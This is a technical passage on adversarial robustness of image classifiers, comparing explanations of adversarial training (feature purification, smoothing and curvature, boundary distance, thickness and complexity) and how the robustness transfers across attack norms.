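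That attack changes each individual pattern by only 0.001. A ReLU neuron can be robust to it by responding to one pattern and staying at zero until the signal passes a threshold, such as 0.05. Patterns that are present still activate the neuron, because only the attack's changes are too small to pass the threshold. A linear classifier has no such threshold. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust on this data, even though a linear rule separates the classes. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that small networks can be accurate after ordinary training but fail under adversarial training.

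Under these assumptions, ordinary training gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training with a one-step attack removes most of the dense mixture, and the network then resists every perturbation of the same size, including those the one-step attack does not find. Enough of the signal remains after the attack for the network to keep using it, whereas in Li and Li's theorem the attack almost erases the signal, so training ends in memorisation. Which theorem better describes real images depends on how much of the useful signal remains after attacks of the usual radius.

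To look for purification in real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, using a similarity score of 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, most neurons kept nearly the same direction, with a similarity of roughly 0.8 or more, while neither ordinary nor adversarial training left them close to their random starting weights. In ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42% with these small changes. However, adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights, which makes a high similarity more likely. The comparison shows that small changes to existing features are enough for considerable robustness, but it does not show that adversarial training from random weights reaches the same features.

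### Gradients that look meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of the loss with respect to the input as images. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. On CIFAR-10 the $\ell_2$ radius was 4.7, about 15 times the training radius. Attacks on an ordinary network produced noisy versions of the original image, but attacks on an adversarially trained network produced images that often looked like members of another class. They concluded that adversarially trained networks learn features closer to those people use. They called the experiments exploratory, and whether a gradient looks meaningful depends on the viewer.

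Ilyas and colleagues derived a similar effect for two normally distributed classes with means $\pm\mu$. The ordinary classifier divides each coordinate of $\mu$ by that coordinate's variance $\sigma^2$ to get its weight. For small attack radii, adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks replaces the variance by

$$\sigma_r^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\sigma^2+\tfrac14\sigma^4}$$

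where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attack and positive with one. (The proof covers a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of coordinates grows.)

In the earlier example with two equally useful coordinates, the means are $(1,\,0.1)$ and the variances are $(1,\,0.01)$. The ordinary weights are $(1,\,10)$, so the classifier depends mostly on the fragile coordinate. If $1/\lambda=0.1$, the weights become about $(0.84,\,0.73)$. The cosine similarity between the gradient of the score and the line joining the two class means rises from 0.20 to 0.82. Moving an input along the gradient then makes it look more like the other class, as happened in the enlarged attacks of Tsipras and colleagues.

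A proponent of the smoothing view can also explain these pictures. In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) expand the worst-case loss into the ordinary loss and a slope penalty. The ordinary loss orients the decision boundary to separate the classes, and the penalty makes the function smooth near the data. They argue that the two together are enough to produce recognisable gradients. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a constant function is smooth but its gradient is zero everywhere.

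They tested this by training networks with smoothness penalties and inspecting the adversarial perturbations, which were recognisable. Penalties that gave less robustness also gave less recognisable perturbations, though they describe this evidence as qualitative. They also cite Anil and colleagues, who found recognisable gradients after limiting how steep a network could be, and Kaur and colleagues, who found them with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. Recognisable gradients are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two views.

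### Sparse saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output, often by displaying the gradient of the output. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) found that the maps of networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were much sparser than those of ordinary networks, meaning that only a few pixels had much effect. This could mean the networks had learned to use only a few robust features.

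Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, derive the sparsity from the slope penalty. They study two-layer ReLU networks and two classes, with a training objective that combines three terms: the ordinary loss, $\varepsilon$ times a nonlocal total variation, and $\lambda$ times the usual penalty on squared weights. As the training set and the network grow and $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at suitable rates, some sequence of the best networks converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible ordinary loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

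$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the data and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$, which must be positive and finite. The term $[f]$ is the smallest weight penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent $f$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. $\ell_1$ penalties tend to set many entries to zero, as $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ did with the weights on the weak features in the toy distribution.

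The theorem has several limits:

- Its objective coincides with adversarial training only for certain losses, not for cross-entropy. In a test on CIFAR-10, the two methods gave very similar robustness and sparsity.
- Like the earlier theorems on small radii, it requires data everywhere in the region.
- The quantity $(\ln n)^{3/2}/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ must approach zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$, one of the choices the theorem allows, it is still about 6 for 50,000 examples.

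Measurements on deep networks still agree with the theorem. Lunk and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and increased the share of its entries close to zero. This happened even at small radii, where clean accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training.

Neither training against $\ell_2$ attacks nor stronger weight penalties made the gradients sparser by a second measure, Hoyer sparsity. The slope penalty explains this difference, because its $\ell_2$ form doesn't favour zeros. Yet the enlarged attacks of Tsipras and colleagues also produced recognisable images for networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Recognisable features therefore don't require sparse gradients, and the sparsity depends on the attacks used in training.

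### Whether the two views compete

For a linear classifier, the two views describe the same change, because the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ both reduces slope and removes weak features. The views are similarly connected under Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features. If a feature is a linear function $v\cdot x+c$ with usefulness $\rho$, an attack lowers its usefulness to $\rho-\varepsilon\|v\|_*$, so the feature is non-robust when its slope is too large relative to its usefulness.

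In a deep network, purification also changes features and smoothness together. When a neuron stops responding to small signals, it no longer responds to the dense mixture, and the function becomes flatter near the data.

The views can still differ on why an ordinary network is steep. If ordinary training merely fails to remove the steepness, a smoother network could be equally accurate, as in the limit that Lunk and colleagues analyse. If the steep directions help predict the label, flattening them discards information and can lower clean accuracy, as in the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. The seemingly mislabelled images are good evidence that some steep directions do predict the label. Nakkiran's alterations suggest that other steep directions don't, and neither experiment measures how much of a network's vulnerability comes from each kind.

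## Whether the geometry changes near unseen images, and whether that causes the robustness

If adversarial training made a network robust only to small perturbations of its training images, the loss and the decision boundary around other images would look much as they do after ordinary training. Researchers can check this by measuring both around test images. If the geometry does change there, the change might cause the robustness or merely accompany it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that change the geometry without adversarial training.

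### The loss around test images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around test images before and after adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on adversarial examples for a few more epochs. They chose this over training from scratch because it isolates the effect of the adversarial examples.

For each image they computed the curvature profile, which is the list of all eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ in order of size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so $H$ has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature in one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. If an eigenvalue is $\lambda$, moving a distance $s$ in its direction adds $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$ to the change in loss that the slope alone would produce. If all the eigenvalues were zero, the loss would be locally linear. As before, the calculation compares gradients a finite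 distance apart.

The profiles are averages over 100 random test images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero, so the loss curved strongly in only a few directions. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature. Memorisation alone gives no reason to expect this, because none of these images was in the training set.

The attack results fit the measurements, since fine-tuning nearly closed the large gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD described earlier. It also raised accuracy from 0.5% to 57.2% under seven-step PGD and from 11.0% to 57.5% under DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the scores as linear and steps towards the boundary predicted by that approximation. The fine-tuning examples came from DeepFool, so the network's resistance to PGD cannot come from recognising patterns specific to its training attack.

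The measurement has two weaknesses. It includes no training images, so it does not show how much of the flattening carries over from training images to new ones. The curvature of the loss also depends on the network's confidence, which can change even if the decision boundary does not move. To rule out a change in confidence alone, we need to measure the boundary itself.

### The distance and flatness of the boundary

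In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distances to the decision boundary directly in the input space. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that alters the predicted class, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50 directions. These lengths are upper limits on the true distances, since the search may miss a nearer part of the boundary.

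They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, whose training radius was 0.5. Their accuracy figures imply the following shares of test images for which the boundary lies beyond a given $\ell_2$ distance:

| Distance | Nearest direction, ordinary | Nearest direction, adversarial | Tenth direction, ordinary | Tenth direction, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 95% | 88% | 100% |
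| 0.25 | 2% | 88% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 0% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 19% |

The typical distance to the nearest boundary rose from 0.1–0.25 to 0.5–1. For 40% of the images, the boundary was more than twice the training radius away. Storing a resistant ball around each training image would not explain this change around images the network had never seen.

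Adversarial training pushed the decision boundary back, but the boundary still lies fairly close in many directions, so adversarial examples remain common. For each of the 100 images, the search found 50 perpendicular directions that lead to another class in the robust network, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. Random directions within the space spanned by these 50 also tended to reach the boundary at similar distances.

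To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues took the difference between the scores of the correct class $i$ and another class $j$, $F(x)=z_i(x)-z_j(x)$. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of points where $F=0$. In a direction $t$ of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the size of the boundary's curvature is

$$\frac{|t^{\top}H_F\,t|}{\|\nabla F\|}$$

where $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. For a circular boundary of radius 0.5, given by $F(x)=0.25-\|x\|^2$, the numerator is 2 and the gradient at the boundary has length 1, so the curvature is 2, or 1 divided by the radius. If we multiply all the scores by ten, the numerator and denominator grow equally and the curvature stays the same. This measure therefore doesn't depend on confidence.

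The principal curvatures are the boundary's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, including those of greatest and least bending. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them at each point. Paiton and colleagues used networks with smooth ELU units for this part because ReLU units have kinks.

They measured curvature for 50 test images, at boundary points in ten directions per image. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both at the points that attacks found and between pairs of test images, and the effect was larger close to the images. The two networks differed greatly in curvature along the directions that attacks use, and less along random directions. This agrees with the curvature profiles, in which only a few directions had much curvature that training could reduce. An experiment that tested only random directions would therefore underestimate the change.

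The training method also affected the boundary more than the network's architecture or clean accuracy did. This comparison used only four CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of two designs, each trained once. For the larger design, a WideResNet-70-16, the curvature data cover only ten images. Distance measurements on MNIST networks varied little across five random starting points, which gives some reassurance about the single runs.

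Adversarial training also changed the classes across the nearby boundary. In the ResNet-50, it increased the variety of classes found near an image for eight of the ten original classes, all except birds and ships. In the larger network, it did so for only six. The arrangement of classes around an unseen image thus seems to change along with the distance and the flatness, though less consistently.

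### Lowering the curvature without adversarial training

These measurements show that robustness and flatness occur together. To test whether flatness causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty called CURE (curvature regularisation), which lowers the curvature without training the network to classify attacked images.

Their starting point is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, which equals an average over random directions $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution:

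$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\mathbb{E}_z\,\|Hz\|^2$$

Estimating this average well would take many gradients per image. But since few eigenvalues are large, a single well-chosen direction can capture most of the sum. If a Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the sum of squares is 17, and the direction of the first eigenvalue alone gives 16. The gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature, so CURE uses the direction of the FGSM step, scaled to length 1:

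$$z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|_2},\qquad \min_\theta\; L(x)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The number $h$ sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. CURE evaluates a gradient at an altered image, but its objective does not include the loss at that image. Training on FGSM examples uses the same direction but does include that loss, and at large radii it gives no resistance to PGD.

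Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks already trained in the ordinary way. They then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 10-step PGD at a radius of 12/255 on SVHN.

| Dataset, network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
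| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 96.3% | 91.1% | 93% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% |

CURE reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. During fine-tuning, the curvature fell while the robust accuracy rose. CURE's penalty acts on one direction per image, but the overall curvature, estimated from 100 random directions, also fell. By the end, the ResNet-18's curvature profile closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network.

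A penalty on changes in the gradient could have produced gradient masking instead of robustness, but the attack results suggest that it did not. With 40 or 100 PGD steps, the wide network's accuracy fell only slightly, to 41.1%. Under SPSA, which estimates slopes from loss values instead of using the network's gradients, accuracy was 44.5%. If gradient masking had weakened PGD, SPSA should have lowered accuracy much more than PGD did, but it lowered it somewhat less. These tests predate AutoAttack, and accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, so the true figure may be below 41.1%.

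CURE is good evidence that lowering the curvature can create most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. It is weaker evidence about curvature alone, because shrinking all the gradients also lowers the penalty, which is the squared difference between the gradients at the two points. If those gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the penalty is 2. Halving both reduces it to 0.5, although the direction changes just as much between the points. Some of the robustness may therefore come from smaller gradients.

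A flat loss also can't protect an image unless the network already classifies it correctly, with some room before the prediction changes. This helps explain why some of the networks that Dong and colleagues trained on random labels had low curvature but almost no robustness on new images. Their loss on those images was high even without an attack.

### What the remaining gap could mean

CURE trails adversarial training by 7.4 points for the ResNet-18 and 4.4 for the wide network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from effects that a second-order analysis leaves out, or from a poor choice of $h$ and $\gamma$. The comparison is also loose, because they took the CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues, who trained from scratch, while the CURE networks were fine-tuned for 20 epochs.

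The choice of direction could contribute too. In the earlier example of a failed one-step attack, the loss sloped only in the first coordinate and curved only in the second. CURE would therefore use the first coordinate as its direction, and the gradient doesn't change along it. The penalty is zero, even though an attacker can raise the loss by 1.01 within a radius of 0.1.

Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the fixed direction with a search of the whole ball. It looks for the largest departure of the loss from its straight-line approximation:

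$$\Gamma=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|$$

In the example, $\Gamma$ is 1.0, so this penalty acts on the curvature that CURE misses. The definition also gives a bound on the worst loss:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_*+\Gamma$$

This inequality involves no approximation. If a network has a low loss, a small slope and a small $\Gamma$ at an image, it is robust there however it was trained, provided that the search finds the largest departure from linearity. These conditions aren't necessary, because the loss may also bend downwards, which makes $\Gamma$ large without helping the attacker.

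The inequality applies to each image separately, so it does not explain why low values on training images should lead to low values on others. Measurements on test images show that they do to a considerable extent. The search makes the method more like adversarial training than CURE is, so CURE is the cleaner test of whether training on attacked images is needed.

### Why a robust boundary may also be more complicated

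The finding that robust networks have flatter boundaries seems to conflict with the conclusion of Mądry and colleagues that a robust boundary can be much more complicated than an ordinary one. In their illustration, a straight line separates the points but cuts through some of the $\ell_\infty$ balls around them. Keeping every ball on the correct side requires a boundary with several bends.

Their experiments on network size support the idea indirectly. On MNIST, they started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks failed at the robust task. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. Even without adversarial training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially at small perturbation radii.

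These experiments show that a network needs more capacity to compute a robust function, but they do not measure the shape of the decision boundary. The extra capacity could serve another purpose. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, for instance, a robust network needs neurons that filter out small signals, which a linear classifier lacks.

A small example shows how a boundary can be flatter near the data and more complicated overall. Put two points of one class at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and a point of the other class at $(2,1)$. The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes, and an $\ell_2$ attacker can push any of the points to it with a perturbation of size 0.5. No other straight separating line is farther than 0.5 from all three points.

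But points of opposite classes are about 2.24 apart, so their balls don't overlap until the radius reaches 1.12. The boundary that stays this far from every point has two straight pieces, which meet in a V at $(2,-1.5)$. Each piece runs halfway between $(2,1)$ and one of the other points. The boundary is flat where it comes closest to the data, and its only bend is 2.5 away from all three points. Measuring curvature at the nearest boundary points would give zero, while counting straight pieces would give two for the robust boundary and one for the ordinary one.

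Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, define complexity as this number of linear pieces. They look for the attack radius at which real data require more pieces. For an image with $d$ input numbers, they take its $d$ nearest neighbours from another class. One flat boundary can separate the image from these neighbours, unless the points line up in a special way. They then measure the image's distance $r'$ to the neighbours' convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. An attacker who can move the image by $r'$ can place it in the hull, where no flat boundary can give it the original label and still classify all the neighbours correctly.

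In the three-point example, the hull of $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ is the segment between them, and $(2,1)$ is 1 away from it, so $r'=1$. This is less than 1.12, so a robust boundary at radius 1 has to bend. The test is conservative, because if the attacker may move all the points, a straight line fails at any radius above 0.5.

For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance to the hull is 0.578 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 1.375. At radii between these two values, the balls around training images of different classes don't overlap, but a robust boundary needs at least one bend that an accurate boundary might not. For SVHN, the corresponding figures are 0.255 and 0.788. For MNIST, the smallest distance to the hull (1.654) is larger than half the smallest distance between classes (1.199), so the test gives no evidence that robust training on MNIST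 needs a more complex boundary.

Kienitz and colleagues also compared thirteen published robust CIFAR-10 networks with networks of the same architectures that they trained in the ordinary way. They tested the networks on 132 images, each moved by less than 1.375 to reach the hull. In the four pairs they describe in detail, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the moved images the same class they gave the originals, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary networks. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

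This result may not extend to the whole boundary. It comes from only 132 test points, and Kienitz and colleagues assume that an extra bend in one small neighbourhood makes the boundary more complex overall. The test also partly measures robustness again, because a robust network is expected to keep its prediction under a small change. It detects one kind of bend and would miss the sharp curvature that other measurements find in ordinary networks close to the data.

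Most of the 132 images are blurred and show no recognisable object, so training a network to give them their original labels may teach it labels that no longer fit. When Kienitz and colleagues added 26,608 such images to the CIFAR-10 training set with their original labels, clean accuracy fell on test images but not on the original training images. Some of the complexity that a large training radius requires may therefore come from points that have no correct label.

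The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the boundary. Adversarial training penalises a fold that brings the boundary within $\varepsilon$ of an image, but not a bend farther away. A network with enough capacity can remove the folds near the data and add bends between distant groups of images. A simpler network may be limited to a nearly straight boundary that cuts through the $\varepsilon$-balls around some images. The networks of Paiton and colleagues may not have needed the extra bends, since their training radius of 0.5 was below 0.578.

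### Whether the data leave enough room

A robust boundary can exist only where images of different classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels in each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
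| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every case the distance is more than twice the radius, so balls around images of different classes don't overlap.

The paper proves that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for data with this property. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For an input $x$, compute

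$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}_i)$$

for every class $i$, where $\mathcal{X}_i$ is the set of all possible images of that class, and choose the class with the lowest value. An unaltered image has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for the others. Moving it by less than $r$ raises the first value to below 1 and leaves the others above 1, so the prediction stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 training figure, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual radius.

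This function is also locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$, or about 9.4 for CIFAR-10. This means that its output changes by at most $1/r$ times the distance moved, for all movements up to a given size. So in principle, high accuracy doesn't require a steep function at the usual radii.

The rule depends on knowing every possible image of a class, which nobody does. If we use only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. This can mislabel a test image, because the image may be far from every training image of a different class and even farther from every training image of its own. The theorem rules out overlapping classes as the reason for poor robustness on these datasets, but it doesn't show that 50,000 images are enough to find the robust classifier. Even when the balls are separate, some images inside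 them may be unrecognisable, as the blurred images on the hull illustrate.

The paper then estimated local Lipschitz constants for networks trained by several methods. The smoothest and most robust networks came from adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training, which adds extra images labeled by another classifier. All three methods also produced large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without attacks.

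Adding dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training. It also improved clean accuracy, robust accuracy and smoothness on test images. Dropout is a general remedy for overfitting and involves no attack, so the improvement in both smoothness and robustness suggests that ordinary overfitting partly limits both on new images. The memorisation view would predict this for the gap that remains.

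### How thick the boundary is

A boundary's distance from an image doesn't show how abruptly the network's output changes on the way across. Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure this with a quantity they call boundary thickness. They draw a straight line from an image $x_r$, which the network puts in class $i$, to an adversarial example $x_s$ aimed at another class $j$. Let $g(x)$ be the probability of class $i$ minus the probability of class $j$. The thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which $g$ lies between two chosen values:

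$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1\mathbb{1}\{\alpha<g(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\Big],\qquad x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$$

They mostly used $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$. This covers the stretch from the boundary to the point where class $i$ leads by 75 percentage points.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the thickness with these values is $\ln 7/\|w\|_2$. The weights $(2,-1)$ from the earlier example give $1.95/2.24=0.87$. Multiplying them by ten reduces the thickness to 0.087 without moving the boundary. Thickness therefore depends on confidence, unlike the distance to the boundary, so a network can have a thin boundary that is far from the data.

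Yang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time. Larger initial learning rates, two penalties on large weights, early stopping and cutout all made the boundary thicker. Across these networks, thicker boundaries went with higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy. The average distance to the boundary, measured along the direction of an attack, did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

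The thickness measurements show that networks with similar boundary distances at their training images can differ in how well their robustness carries over to new images. Thickness was measured from training images, so this is not direct evidence about the geometry near new ones. An abrupt change in output close to a training image may be a sign of memorisation, which would agree with Dong and colleagues' finding that discouraging overconfident predictions reduces robust overfitting.

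Yang and colleagues also linked boundary thickness to fragile features. They repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with seemingly mislabelled images, using four ordinary networks with boundaries of different thickness to alter the images. The thicker the source network's boundary, the less a new network trained on those images learned about real ones. The source networks' clean accuracy could not explain this pattern. So a network's geometry and the features it uses changed together even without adversarial training.

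A thick boundary isn't enough to make a network robust, however. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training, but a CIFAR-10 network trained with it classified only 2.0% of images correctly under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Yang and colleagues also blended images with pure noise, which they assigned to an eleventh class. This thickened the boundary further and raised robust accuracy to 11.7%, still far below the 36.3% that CURE reached with the same type of network and the same number of attack steps.

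## Whether the gain reaches attacks that were not trained on

Adversarial training can change a network's behaviour around new images and still protect them only against the kind of alteration used in training. There are four ways to test how far the protection transfers:

- **New inputs, same attack.** PGD training passes this test only in part.
- **A stronger search of the same ball.** This test exposes gradient masking.
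- **A larger radius or another norm.** The attacker may now use changes that the training ball did not contain.
- **A different kind of change.** Examples are a rotated picture or a reworded message, for which a small radius in pixel values means little.

### What to expect outside the training ball

On the memorisation view, protection stops at the edges of the training balls. The overlap between balls in different norms can be small. An $\ell_2$ change of length 0.03 cannot change any pixel value by more than 0.03, so an image that is safe within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.03 is also safe within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.03. But tests on CIFAR-10 often use a much larger $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

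The smoothing view predicts more transfer. Suppose the loss gradient has $k$ nonzero entries of equal magnitude, and their absolute values add up to $G$. To first order, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius 0.03 raises the loss by $0.03\,G$, an $\ell_2$ attacker with radius 0.5 by $0.5\,G/\sqrt{k}$, and an $\ell_1$ attacker with radius 12 by $12\,G/k$.

| Non-zero slopes, $k$ | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
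|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (all) | $0.030\,G$ | $0.009\,G$ | $0.004\,G$ |
| 300 | $0.030\,G$ | $0.029\,G$ | $0.040\,G$ |
| 100 | $0.030\,G$ | $0.050\,G$ | $0.120\,G$ |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks lowers $G$, which weakens $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. But it also makes the gradient sparser, as Lunk and colleagues found, and a sparse gradient favours $\ell_2$ and especially $\ell_1$ attacks. So an $\ell_\infty$-trained network should gain some resistance to $\ell_2$ attacks and less to $\ell_1$ attacks.

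We can infer little about rotation from this calculation, because turning a digit by 20 degrees changes many pixels from black to white, and no linear approximation holds that far from the original image.

The changed-features view doesn't firmly predict whether robustness transfers to other attacks either. Ilyas and colleagues define a robust feature relative to a set of perturbations, so a feature that stays predictive under small changes in brightness may not stay predictive under rotation. If training makes a network rely on the shapes that people use, we might expect some robustness to rotation, but the definition doesn't require it.

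### Images under other norms

Most of the image tests described here date from 2018 to 2021. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time and tested each against all three. It also trained networks on the union of the three balls, in three ways. One method runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and trains on the most damaging result, and another trains on all three results. The third method, multi steepest descent, combines the norms inside a single attack. At every step it tries one move for each norm $p$ and keeps the one with the highest loss:

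$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\text{the } \delta_p^{t+1} \text{ with the highest } L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{t+1},y)$$

Here $v_p$ is the steepest step under norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ projects the result back into that norm's ball. The search can therefore switch between norms as it runs. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

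| Trained against | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Union, most damaging result | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Union, all results | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Union, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

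The $\ell_\infty$-trained network did almost as well against $\ell_2$ attacks as the network trained on them. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network had 0.0% accuracy at the same $\ell_2$ radius, so a substantial part of the gain transferred to $\ell_2$ attacks, and it did so on new images. Against $\ell_1$ attacks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network had only 16.0% accuracy. This order agrees with the slope calculation for a moderately sparse gradient.

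The $\ell_2$-trained network kept 46.6% accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks, even though an $\ell_1$ attacker with radius 12 can change twelve input values across their whole range, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 3.5. Its robustness evidently extends well beyond its training ball in some directions. The $\ell_1$-trained network failed even against $\ell_1$ attacks. It resisted PGD reasonably well but not gradient-free attacks, which suggests gradient masking.

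Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, training on the union of the three norms with multi steepest descent raised accuracy against all attacks from 15.6% to 47.0%, but lowered it by 2.7 points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2.2 points on clean images. The same network design can therefore resist attacks in all three norms fairly well. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network was weak mainly because its training attack left out the other two norms.

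The protection also reaches somewhat beyond the training radius, as the boundary distances that Paiton and colleagues measured around test images showed.

The measured gain also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) reports the $\ell_2$ change needed to fool a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For an attack that used gradients, adversarial training increased this change from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of about 17. For attacks that see only the predicted label, adversarial training still increased the change, but by a smaller factor. Rahmati and colleagues attribute the smaller factor to the trained network's flatter boundary, whose direction is easier to estimate from a few labels. But label-only attacks limited to a few queries also need a larger change to fool the ordinary network, which by itself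 lowers the factor.

### How networks for digits exploited the norm

The clearest early failures to carry over to other attacks were on MNIST. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* classified 90.3% of digits correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.3, but only 13.6% under $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 2 and 4.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks of radius 10.

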